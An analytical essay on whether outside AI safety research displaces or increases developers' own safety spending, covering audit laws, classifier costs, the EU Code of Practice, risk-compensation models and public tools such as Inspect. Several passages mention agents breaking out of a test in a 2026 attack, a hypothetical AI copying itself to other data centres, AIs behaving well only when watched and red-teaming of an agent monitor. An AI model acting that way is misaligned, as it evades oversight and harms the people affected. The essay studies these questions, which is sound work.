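The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for independent audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined it, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge. A company that breaks the pledge can buy chips with the money that a company keeping it has to spend on audits.

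The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 48 minutes in the first half of 2026. If following the law is expensive, fear of bad publicity or a stricter law will have to give companies a stronger reason to comply than the fines do.

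Even a law that applies to everyone can cost careful developers more. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them, and auditors check whether they comply with the law. A developer that promises more testing probably gives its auditor more to check and is more likely to break a promise. Some developers may respond by promising less. The audit will also do little for safety unless it finds problems that the developer must then fix.

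Industry groups also worry about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The $500 million threshold exempts small companies from the Illinois audit, but a developer with rich investors and few customers could also train a very powerful model without having to hire an auditor.

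The Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028, and Congress may change the rules before then. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Her proposal would probably preserve the Illinois audits if Congress required anything weaker.

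## Research that leads companies to spend more on safety

An audit law forces developers to spend money on safety. Some research leads them to spend more by choice, or raises what the rules require of them. The displacement argument mostly doesn't cover such research, because it assumes outside work is a finished product that a developer can use in place of its own.

A developer that gets a cheaper way to run filters, rather than a free filter, still has to do the filtering itself, but it can protect more users per dollar. It may then protect so many more users that its total spending rises.

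### When safety gets cheaper

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is E at every price, halving a safeguard's price multiplies its use by 2^E. Each unit costs half as much, so total spending changes by a factor of 2^E ÷ 2.

| Elasticity | Change in use when the price halves | Change in spending |
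|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

The developer uses more of the safeguard in every row but spends more only when the elasticity is above 1. The elasticity is exactly 1 in the earlier example with logarithms, where a better search tool left the developer's spending unchanged.

Even when the price elasticity of demand for safety is 0.5, making safety cheaper compares well with supplying finished work for free. If the price halves, a developer that used to spend $5 million would spend about $3.5 million and get safety that would have cost $7.1 million at the old price. It would save $1.5 million and gain $2.1 million worth of safety. In the basic one-budget example, outsiders would have to supply about $1.5 million worth of finished work to save the developer as much, and total safety would rise by less than $0.1 million.

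This changes the break-even point a lot. If the developer spent all the savings on capabilities, the cheaper safeguard would still do more good than harm as long as a dollar of safety work did more than about 0.7 times as much good as a dollar of capability spending did harm. For the finished work, that ratio would have to be above 19. A project can therefore be worth funding even if it would lower a developer's safety spending.

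The price elasticity of a developer's demand for safety depends mostly on how much it has left to protect. A developer that monitors only one in ten of its coding agents because monitoring is expensive could use a cheaper monitor to cover many more, while one that already monitors all of them has less use for it. If a law requires a fixed result and the developer would never do more than the law requires, the elasticity is zero, so halving the price halves the developer's spending without changing the level of safety.

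### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are extra AI models that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype refused too many requests and needed a lot of extra computing power, while an updated version had "moderate" added compute costs. A later Anthropic post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the increase in compute costs at 23.7% and the increase in refusals of harmless queries at 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the next version, says these costs "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 system.

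Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026. Adding 23.7% to that would have cost about $560 million, well above the rough estimate of $360 million for all its safety research compute in the same period. The $2.38 billion may already include some screening. Refusals can also cost the company revenue, since a customer whose harmless question is refused may go elsewhere.

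The 2026 version uses small classifiers to check all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to classifiers that need more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this system used one-fortieth of the compute of the researchers' baseline and had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real user traffic.

Dividing 23.7% by 40 doesn't give the new version's compute overhead, because the baseline is a different classifier from the 2025 system. The refusal figures are more comparable. If the earlier 0.38% is a rate on production traffic, as the paper treats it, refusals fell by about 87%, but Anthropic's posts describe the 0.38% as an increase.

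These figures don't show whether Anthropic now spends more on classifiers in total. It may not, because a company can't screen more than all of its traffic. If a company screened a fifth of its conversations and the cost of screening each one fell by nine-tenths, it could screen all of them for half of what it spent before. Its spending would rise only if traffic grew a great deal or it started screening for other dangers as well.

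Any spending on such classifiers is an increase for a developer that had none because they cost too much. Anthropic did this research itself, but it is outside work for a rival that uses the published method. The same paper could therefore reduce safety spending at one company and raise it at another, while making both companies' models safer.

### Evidence of danger

Research can also change how much safety a developer thinks it needs. In the one-budget example, the gain from safety can be multiplied by a number b that stands for how serious the developer believes the danger to be. With no outside work, the developer then spends

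s = 100b / (b + 19)

When b is 1, the company spends 5, as before. If an outside study convinces it that the danger is twice as serious, b rises to 2 and it spends about 9.5. If the study instead convinces it that the danger is half as serious, b falls to 0.5 and it spends about 2.6.

A study may find more danger than a developer expected or less, so a funder can't assume that it will raise safety spending. Suppose a developer thinks a test is equally likely to show that the danger is 1.5 times as serious as it believed or only half as serious. It would spend 7.3 after the bad result and 2.6 after the good one, or 4.9 on average, which is slightly less than it spends now. If the developer's beliefs are about right, the test is valuable mainly because it helps the developer spend more when the danger is high and less when it is low, but it doesn't raise average spending. Evidence does raise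 average spending when developers underestimate the danger, or when it reaches customers and governments who underestimate the danger and then ask for more safety.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest recent example of a developer underestimating a danger. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, it makes sense for a company to keep increasing its safety effort as its systems become more capable and harder to align, and OpenAI had not increased its effort enough.

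The post gives no spending figures to support its claim that companies have had stronger reasons to invest in safety since the attack. The relatively high pay OpenAI offered for an agent safety job that September fits the claim, but one job is weak evidence about a whole budget. Comparing budgets from before and after July 2026 would be a better check. The comparison would have to include safety topics unrelated to the attack, because if agent security grew from 10% to 20% of a developer's safety spending while the total stayed the same, the attack only moved money between safety problems.

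The attack was also an accident, and research may influence companies less than accidents do. If researchers had shown a month earlier that groups of agents could break out of a test, developers could have told themselves that it would never happen outside a laboratory. But the research would have provided evidence without anyone being hacked.

### How a published method can raise the legal standard

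The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can follow a code of practice to help show that they meet these duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool developed by 13 independent experts. The experts who led work on its safety chapter expected the extra duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

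The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between "best practice" and the "state of the art". Best practice is what companies with such models accept as the best available methods. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Under a best-practice standard, companies could avoid an expensive new method by all declining to adopt it. A state-of-the-art standard lets outside researchers raise the requirement without the companies' agreement.

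The Code commits its signatories more directly to using better tests than to using better safeguards. They must use methods that are at least state of the art when they test models, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. Their safety measures only have to be "appropriate", though the Code's introduction adds that this will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

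Suppose a university publishes a much better test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Code lists a material improvement in testing methods among the possible grounds for a company to update its safety report on a model already on sale. The company then needs staff and computing power to run the new test or an equally good one. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Four people who each cost $500,000 a year would cost about $160,000 over that time, excluding compute. If the company had not planned such a test, the university's research has increased its safety spending.

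The Code can also help companies spend less. It encourages them to share testing methods and infrastructure, and it doesn't require them to repeat assessments that still apply. A company that achieves equal or better safety at lower cost can present its method as an advance in the state of the art. A free test that replaces an equally demanding one would save a company money whether or not the Code applied.

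It is also unclear who decides what counts as the state of the art. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify it or settle competing claims about it. They propose that anyone, including academics and civil society groups, should be able to advance it, and that the EU's AI Office should formally assess it. Until someone is responsible for this assessment, a company can argue that its existing test is good enough.

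Eder and colleagues would also require a method to be technically feasible, open to independent checks, and proportionate, meaning its benefits justify its burden. A classifier that adds 23.7% to computing costs might fail this legal test of proportionality for a moderate risk, while a far cheaper one would pass. Research that cuts the cost of a safeguard could therefore make it compulsory for companies that would not otherwise have used it. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same proposal, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, which would let researchers see when this happens.

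There is little evidence yet on whether the Code has raised spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence even on how well AI risk management works in practice. But companies that follow the Code have to tell the AI Office what resources they gave their testing teams. The Office could compare these reports from before and after a new method appeared, and publish the totals without naming companies.

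### Staff who can use outside results

Before a company can use most outside research, its staff have to notice a paper, judge whether it is right and adapt it to the company's own models. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity, and argued in 1990 that a company builds it largely by doing related research itself. A company that cuts its own research saves money but also benefits less from research done elsewhere.

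This changes the one-budget model considerably. In the basic version, the developer can use all the outside work however little it spends. Suppose instead that it can use 10% of the work for every $1 million it spends on its own safety staff, up to all of it at $10 million. A developer that spends s, in millions, and receives outside work worth e then has total safety of

s + (s / 10) × e = s × (1 + e / 10)

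Outside work now acts like a price cut, so with logarithmic returns the developer keeps spending 5. If outsiders supply work worth 2, the developer can use half of it, and total safety rises from 5 to 6. In the basic version, the same outside work would lead the developer to cut its spending to 3.1, and total safety would rise only to 5.1.

The effect should be strongest for research that takes skill to apply. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is hard to learn or isn't aimed at the firm's needs. A theory of why models learn to deceive fits this description well. But one engineer might get a filter with installation instructions running in an afternoon, so the basic model describes that case better.

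The Code gives companies another reason to keep such staff. Testing teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for, which a member might show with a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. Companies also commit to giving the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate staff, money, computing power and information. To meet these requirements, a company using a free test still needs qualified people to run it.

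The best evidence that spending rises comes from outside AI, in Adams's survey of industrial laboratories, described earlier. For AI developers, it would be useful to know how many staff hours go into adapting outside safety research and what those staff would otherwise have worked on. If they came from another safety team, the company has used the research without spending more on safety.

### Telling real spending from display

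A developer faced with alarming evidence may respond with low-cost measures that look good, such as publishing reassuring test scores or appointing an advisory board with no power over releases. Some people in the field think that safety work at AI companies generally improves the companies' image more than their actual safety. If they are right, outside evidence might lead to many announcements and little extra safety.

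Announcements are poor evidence of spending, but measures that are easy to see can still be useful. Redwood Research considers it an advantage if outsiders can check that a company has carried out a measure. The important question is whether the company's response adds to the safety budget and can change what the company does.

If a developer spends $1 million on a public test for deception but takes $800,000 of that from the team trying to find its cause, safety spending rises by only $200,000, and the company may understand deception less well than before. A lasting increase is more convincing, because a company that only wanted good publicity can stop paying once press coverage fades.

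A company can spend a lot on a useless safety report. A test is more than a display if a bad result would delay a release and the company decided beforehand what would count as bad. The Code comes close to requiring this. Companies set measurable risk levels in advance and commit to releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. However, they set the levels themselves, so a company could choose ones it expects to pass.

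Outside evaluators make this harder. The Code requires them unless a new model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. These samples might reveal that a test is much easier than its name suggests, though they won't show whether the model is safe.

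### Which work is likely to raise spending

Research on the same topic can either replace company safety spending or add to it, so it helps to sort projects by what they change for the developer. The middle column below is a judgement that good budget records could prove wrong.

| Safety work | Likely effect on company spending | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A finished tool that developers were about to build | Replaces it | They can cancel their own projects, and little work remains |
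| A cheaper version of a safeguard they already use everywhere | Replaces some of it | The bill falls, and there is little left to cover |
| A cheaper version of a safeguard they use rarely or not at all | Probably raises it | More uses become worth paying for, and rules may come to require it |
| Evidence that a danger is worse than developers believed | Raises it, if they respond with more than display | They, or the people who put pressure on them, want more protection |
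| A more demanding test for a danger that the EU Code covers | Raises it | The Code calls for state-of-the-art testing, which takes staff and compute |
| An early finding that needs a lot of adaptation | Probably raises it a little | Developers need skilled staff of their own to use it |

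## How safer systems affect risk-taking and warning signs

Safety work done outside AI companies can fail to make the world safer even if no developer cuts its safety budget. A developer may release a more powerful model because a new safeguard makes the release seem safe enough. The safeguard may also prevent an accident that would have alarmed a government enough to pass a law.

### Taking more risk because it is safer

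Economists call the first response risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, but it can be hard to detect because drivers take years to notice that their cars have become safer. The evidence is stronger for professional car racing.

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more reliable, so some developers may have released more capable models than they would otherwise have dared to. This effect is separate from the worry that the method itself made models more capable.

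Trammell leaves displacement out of his model by assuming that the developer does no safety work of its own. Outsiders do an amount S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely people use it. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. In the main example, each extra unit of C lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion, and doubling S halves that proportion. In suitable units, the chance of survival is then

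P = exp(−C / S)

and the developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

exp(−C / S) × (C + k)

An extra unit of C raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1 / (C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1 / S. The developer stops where these are equal, which gives

C = S − k and P = exp(k / S − 1)

If S is less than k, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain.

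Suppose k is 1 and outsiders double S from 2 to 4. The developer responds by raising C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. If it had left C at 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. Raising C is still rational by the developer's own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

| Life without AI, compared with the catastrophe | k | Survival when S = 2 | Survival when S = 4 |
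|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 61% | 47% |
| Equally bad | 0 | 37% | 37% |
| Worse | −1 | 22% | 29% |

When S doubles, the developer wants to double C + k. If k is 0, the developer doubles C, and the risk stays the same. If k is 1 and C starts at 1, the developer has to triple C to 3, so C grows faster than S and the risk rises. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, but most people would presumably say k is positive when the catastrophe is human extinction.

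People who value life without AI more than the developer does can lose from the extra safety work. For someone who puts k at 10, the expected payoff would fall from 6.7 to 6.1. A commenter doubted that developers and safety researchers want such different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell agreed that this could be the bigger difference, but said it changes little if one side thinks every risk is, say, twice as large.

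How badly safety work backfires depends on how the danger grows with C. Another commenter pointed out that some uses of AI surely carry no risk of extinction. Trammell answered that C can be measured from the most capable AI that is still certainly safe, and that the result holds even if the danger doesn't rise sharply from there. If P is 1 − (C / S)², for example, the first increases in C add almost no danger. With k = 0, the probability of survival is two-thirds whatever S is. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers it only from 81% to 75%.

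### When developers have no restraint to relax

So far, the developer in the model can raise C without limit. If cost or technology limits C to 3 and k = 1, the developer reaches this limit when S is 4, and further safety work can't lead it to raise C any higher. Doubling S again, to 8, then raises the chance of survival from 47% to 69%.

Early safety improvements in aviation probably led to more deaths by making flying popular. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Later improvements probably saved lives, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Risk compensation seems stronger in motor racing, perhaps because a driver can win by going slightly faster.

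A commenter objected that AI developers weren't holding back much for safety, and might never do so. If a developer is already going as fast as it can, a safer system can't make it go faster, so safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but thought this might well change once AI could bring enormous benefits at a large risk.

Developers have since shown some restraint. Anthropic, for example, delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A free tool that resolved those concerns would presumably have shortened the delay. Whether that would be bad depends on how much of the danger the tool removed.

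The same commenter argued that a world of cautious developers would be much safer if they agreed about the risks, because otherwise the one that sees the least danger will press ahead. A lot of safety research helps people see how dangerous a system is. Trammell welcomed this point, since research that corrects a developer's view of the risk doesn't cause the problem his model describes.

### When safety research keeps advancing

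In Trammell's model, safety work arrives all at once, and the developer gains nothing by waiting for more. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can wait for safety to improve. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which the firms can't influence, rises at a steady speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

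The firms might both race at full speed forever, or they might pace themselves. If they pace themselves, a leader not too far above the threshold waits for its rival and for safety research to catch up, and then both firms advance at speed g without danger. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

The table below uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where disasters occur at a rate of κ times the distance above the threshold. The cutoffs come from their formulas.

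| Speed of safety research (g) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both are | Only pacing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | κ below 2.9 | 2.9 to 7.5 | above 7.5 |
| 0.9 | κ below 2.2 | 2.2 to 4.75 | above 4.75 |
| Close to 1 | κ below 2 | 2 to 4 | above 4 |

Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms don't get as far above the threshold. But it also lets pacing firms grow faster, so they give up less by holding back, and this second effect is larger. When κ is low, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1. In the middle column, two firms that start level at the threshold would both do better if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to.

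When safety improves, firms that pace themselves build stronger AI, like Trammell's developer, but they can avoid danger by staying at the threshold. In Trammell's main example, any useful level of AI carries some risk, and the developer accepts more risk when there is more to gain.

Risk compensation can also happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When g is 0.5 and κ is 8, pacing is the only equilibrium, but if a new way of containing damage cuts κ to 2.5, racing becomes the only equilibrium. Research that makes it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold can therefore backfire, while research that makes the threshold rise faster favours pacing, and a real project may do both. A single large advance can also help when two level firms are far above the threshold. They would otherwise race because waiting for safety research would take too long, but an advance that brings the threshold closer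 can make waiting worthwhile again.

Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that can keep its new models secret for months can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, firms may keep to a safe pace only if they discover each other's new models soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside developers to shorten this delay. Such evaluators could help even if they didn't make any model safer.

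These results assume that firms weigh the danger when they choose their speed. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, the risk cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy or wait, because a catastrophe hurts every player equally whoever causes it. Such a developer would not speed up if systems became safer or slow down if they became more dangerous.

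*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that danger isn't the main influence on risk-taking. Pairs of people played a simple development race. They often chose the unsafe option even in the version with the highest private risk, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. If developers behave similarly, a safety tool may affect their speed less than a rival's new model does. But the players weren't risking a catastrophe, so the experiment is weak evidence about developers who might be risking one.

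### How incidents lead to safety work

The September 2026 argument about displacement came with a second one about warning signs. Incidents make companies, governments and the public more worried, so they put more effort into safety. This effort prevents incidents, so people worry less and the effort falls. The effort includes laws as well as research, so outside work can weaken the response even if no company cuts its budget, because a company may never face the pressure that would have made it spend more.

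An example with invented numbers shows how this can cancel part of the benefit. Suppose there would be 10 serious incidents a year with no safety effort, and each unit of effort prevents one. Companies and governments supply one unit for every incident they see, so the result is 5 incidents and 5 units of effort. Outsiders then add 2 units. Incidents fall to 4 rather than 3, because companies and governments cut their own effort from 5 units to 4, which offsets half of the outside work.

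If companies and governments supplied four units of safety effort per incident, they would offset four-fifths of the gain from safety research. They would offset all of it only if they kept adjusting their effort until incidents reached a fixed number they could tolerate, as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. The argument assumes they do this, but nobody has shown that they have such a number.

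Even complete offsetting takes time. If a university prevents three break-ins this year and governments relax their efforts next year, the people those break-ins would have harmed are still better off. Governments may also react late or too strongly, so their effort could stay above or below its eventual level for years.

Unlike displacement, this response can weaken the effect of any work that prevents visible incidents, even work that no developer would have paid for. It has little effect on research on treaty verification or long-term theory, because neither does much to prevent incidents in the near future.

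People respond only to problems they can see. If an AI behaves well because it knows someone is watching, there will be few incidents, and people will put too little effort into safety. And once an AI can take control from people, its first serious failure may leave nobody able to respond. Reacting to incidents therefore can't be relied on to produce enough safety.

### The response to the Hugging Face attack

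The July 2026 attack tests the first half of the loop, in which an incident leads to more effort. Some of the later events fit this pattern. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

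It is hard to know how much of this the attack caused. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but it dates from July, the month of the attack, so its organisers may have started work on it before the attack happened. AI systems were also becoming more powerful, which could have worried company leaders even without the attack.

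The voluntary White House accord also followed the attack, but Gan notes that it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's race model, the accord's audits could reduce risk, but each developer would still gain as much as before from speeding up. Even if every developer had to put 25% of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule on research speed. If these figures are roughly right, an incident that leads to more audits would reduce risk far less than one that leads to a binding limit on speed.

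The second half of the loop, in which quiet years lead to less effort, is untested. If companies cut their security teams or let their promises lapse after a year without a major incident, that would be fairly good evidence for it. They might not, because an audit law stays in force until somebody repeals it, and a security team can find new problems to work on. An incident could therefore raise safety effort permanently, and preventing later incidents would then reduce effort less than the thermostat comparison implies.

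### Looking safe and being safe

People may also relax because a developer looks safer than it is. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety teams at AI companies do harm partly by making their employers look serious about safety, which helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. The argument also rests on the pessimistic claim that nobody can make such general systems safe while companies are scaling them up so fast. If that is true, a safety team can greatly improve a company's image while barely improving its safety, and outsiders who would otherwise have demanded limits then let the company continue.

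In Trammell's model, a developer that overestimates its safety measures can greatly lower the chance of survival. Suppose k = 1, S = 2, and a safety team that has achieved nothing convinces the developer that S has doubled to 4. The developer raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. If S really had doubled, it would have fallen only to 47%. So telling a developer how little its safety measures have achieved could be as useful as improving them.

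The argument about image applies better to a company having a safety team than to a researcher joining one. Customers and politicians know that a company has a safety team, but few of them can tell whether it is any good. Hiring another capable researcher therefore probably adds little to the company's image but could add a fair amount to its safety. A safety team can also make a company look worse by finding that its model has dangerous abilities, if the company lets the team publish the result.

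80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at AI developers, disagreed with Ellen, saying that working at one can be the best step for some of its readers. Another person replied that if a safety-minded researcher turns down the job, someone less skilled and less motivated will take it, and the company will look almost as good. Ellen answered that people should look beyond individual choices, because if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would notice that something was wrong.

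That might well damage a company's reputation more than a single refusal would, but it would also leave the company with fewer employees who raise concerns about extinction. Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on whether safety work inside companies can succeed, which is what Ellen and the critics disagree about most.

Safety research may also do little to drive the race. Money and competition already give companies reasons to build stronger AI, and they can appeal to national security when someone asks them to slow down. Few seem likely to stop because they lack a particular alignment paper.

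Reliability research, though, does remove a practical obstacle to sales. Businesses hesitate to use an agent that makes things up or deletes their files, so making agents reliable brings in revenue that helps pay for the next model. Risk compensation is therefore a more serious concern for this research, which probably also displaces a lot of company safety spending.

### Should anyone welcome incidents?

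Some people who accept the warning-sign argument hope for more incidents, ideally ones that are alarming but contained. One example would be a repeat of the Hugging Face attack in which the AI also copied itself to other data centres before someone stopped it. Such an incident might prevent something far worse if it led to a treaty.

The people harmed in such an incident would have had no say in it. A hospital that loses its records to a runaway agent is harmed so that others can learn, which makes the harm a negative externality in the same sense as the race. We can reasonably hope that people learn from an incident nobody could have prevented, but letting one happen is much harder to justify, especially for someone whose job is to protect the people it would harm.

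Nobody can choose how large an incident will be. An attack that someone expects to stay contained may spread, and the same weakness that allows an incident small enough to be a useful warning could allow a disaster. Smaller incidents might also lead companies to fix only the visible fault, which would make the next large warning less likely without making the systems much safer.

Governments may also respond badly to dangerous AI, by building their own version faster or, as critics of intervention warn, by passing rules that mainly protect the largest companies from competition. The public may get used to incidents if they become common. If safety researchers are known to welcome accidents, companies and politicians will have good reason to stop trusting their advice.

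Society can sometimes get the benefits of a warning without anyone else being harmed. A campaigner who explained the Hugging Face attack in detail to politicians in Germany reportedly found that many were shocked, which suggests that people can still learn a lot from past incidents. Developers could publish full accounts of their near misses, and researchers could show in closed tests what a system would have done. Campaigners could also prepare good laws in advance, so that governments can pass them if a serious incident happens anyway.

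## How effects and responsibility are divided when many developers use public work

When several developers use the same public safety tool, adding up the money saved and the safety gained is fairly easy if we know what each would have done without it. Deciding how much of the total to credit to the researcher, the funder or any one developer is harder, partly because people want that answer for different reasons.

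### Who uses public safety work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Inspect software in May 2024. Inspect runs tests on AI models, scores the results and keeps detailed logs, and a companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests. The government funds AISI's work, but more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself.

The best evidence that Inspect has replaced other software comes from groups that test models, not from developers. Apollo Research had built its own testing framework and run tens of thousands of samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announced that the group would drop this framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo expected Inspect to gain features "which would take us months to build ourselves", though moving its existing tests across might take weeks. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents,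 is also switching to Inspect. On the website for *Vivaria*, its own testing tool, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects.

Displacement looks high in both cases, but neither group trains frontier models. Apollo expected the switch to help it build better tests faster, so it probably put whatever it saved back into safety. METR has since built its own platform on top of Inspect, so the free software didn't end its spending on testing tools.

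There is less evidence about developers. AISI says companies use Inspect and its related tools, but none of the users it names is a frontier developer. However, The Decoder reported that Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models for deception and other bad behaviour, is based on Inspect, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without Inspect, Anthropic would presumably have written similar code or found it elsewhere. Nobody has published an estimate of what that would have cost.

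Developers give tools away too. AISI uses Anthropic's tool Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator. Inspect Evals also includes Google DeepMind's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which contains 11 tasks that test how well a model can reason about its own situation. To fully calculate what public work saves developers, one would have to subtract what they spend on tools that others use for free.

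METR's evaluations are a different kind of public work because developers can't simply download them. Donations pay for most of them. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts a lot of free use of their models, which uses some of the companies' compute. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, as of August 2026. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *Featured Research* page also lists assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, made without any company's involvement.

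Developers could have bought some of this work. In 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If each was paid $500,000 a year, their time was worth about $58,000, so OpenAI saved little even if it had planned the same exercise. If one engineer at the same salary needed two months to fix the vulnerabilities, the fixes would cost about $83,000, more than OpenAI saved.

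METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk report for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies would give a rival's safety team that access, so none could have produced all of it alone, and the risk report can't have replaced a similar project at any of them.

### Adding up the effects

If a nonprofit publishes a tool that each of four developers would have paid $1 million to build, the developers together have $4 million to spend on something else.

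This total is right only if each developer would have built its own copy. If one of them would have built the tool and published it, as Anthropic did with Petri, the other three would have paid nothing, and the nonprofit frees only $1 million. It also frees only $1 million if the four would have split the cost at $250,000 each. Multiplying a tool's cost by its number of users can therefore overstate the savings several times over.

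The safety gains also add up across users. If the four developers are alike, the tool's total effect is four times its effect on one of them. In an earlier example, a fifth of the savings went to capabilities, and each dollar of usable work did as much net good as preventing 31 cents of capability spending. With four users, that becomes $1.24. If all the savings went to capabilities instead, each dollar would do net harm worth 45 cents with one user and $1.80 with four. The number of users changes the size of the effect, but not whether it is good or harmful. The nonprofit pays for the tool only once, so a good tool with four users does four times as much good for the same donation.

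When the danger is a disaster that would harm everybody, multiplying by four is only roughly right. Suppose each of the four developers has a 10% chance of causing one, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 66%. A tool that halves the risk at one developer raises this to 69%. Using it at all four raises it to 81%, a gain slightly more than four times as large, because making one developer safer is worth more when the others are less likely to cause a disaster.

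But the four risks may stop being independent if everyone uses the same tool. An attack that gets past a shared monitor at one developer will probably get past it at the other three, whereas four separately built monitors might have had different gaps. Replacing four projects with one has this disadvantage even if nobody spends the savings on racing.

The extra spending may increase capabilities less than it seems, because developers bidding for the same scarce chips mostly push up the price.

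### When the users differ

Without the tool, real developers would have acted differently from one another. In the invented example below, the tool is worth $1 million to each developer that uses it, a dollar of safety work offsets the harm from $10 of capability spending, and developers spend all their savings on capabilities. The last column gives the net effect, measured in capability spending prevented.

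| Developer | Safety gained | Money freed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would have built an equally good tool | 0 | $1m | −$1m |
| B would have done half as much | $0.5m | $0.5m | $4.5m |
| C would have done nothing, but uses the free tool | $1m | 0 | $10m |
| D would have done nothing, and ignores the free tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool does harm at A but much good overall, nearly all of it because C uses it. If D used it too, the total would rise from $13.5 million to $23.5 million. A funder could therefore achieve more by helping D install the tool than by paying for a new one that A and B would use.

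The overall effect can be even better when developers differ in caution. The developers that save the most are often the careful ones, and if A is careful enough that its capability spending does no harm, its −$1 million becomes zero. C may be the least careful of the four, and if so, its customers and everyone else probably had the most to gain. The worst case is a careless developer that was forced to build the tool, perhaps by bad publicity, and will spend whatever it saves on racing.

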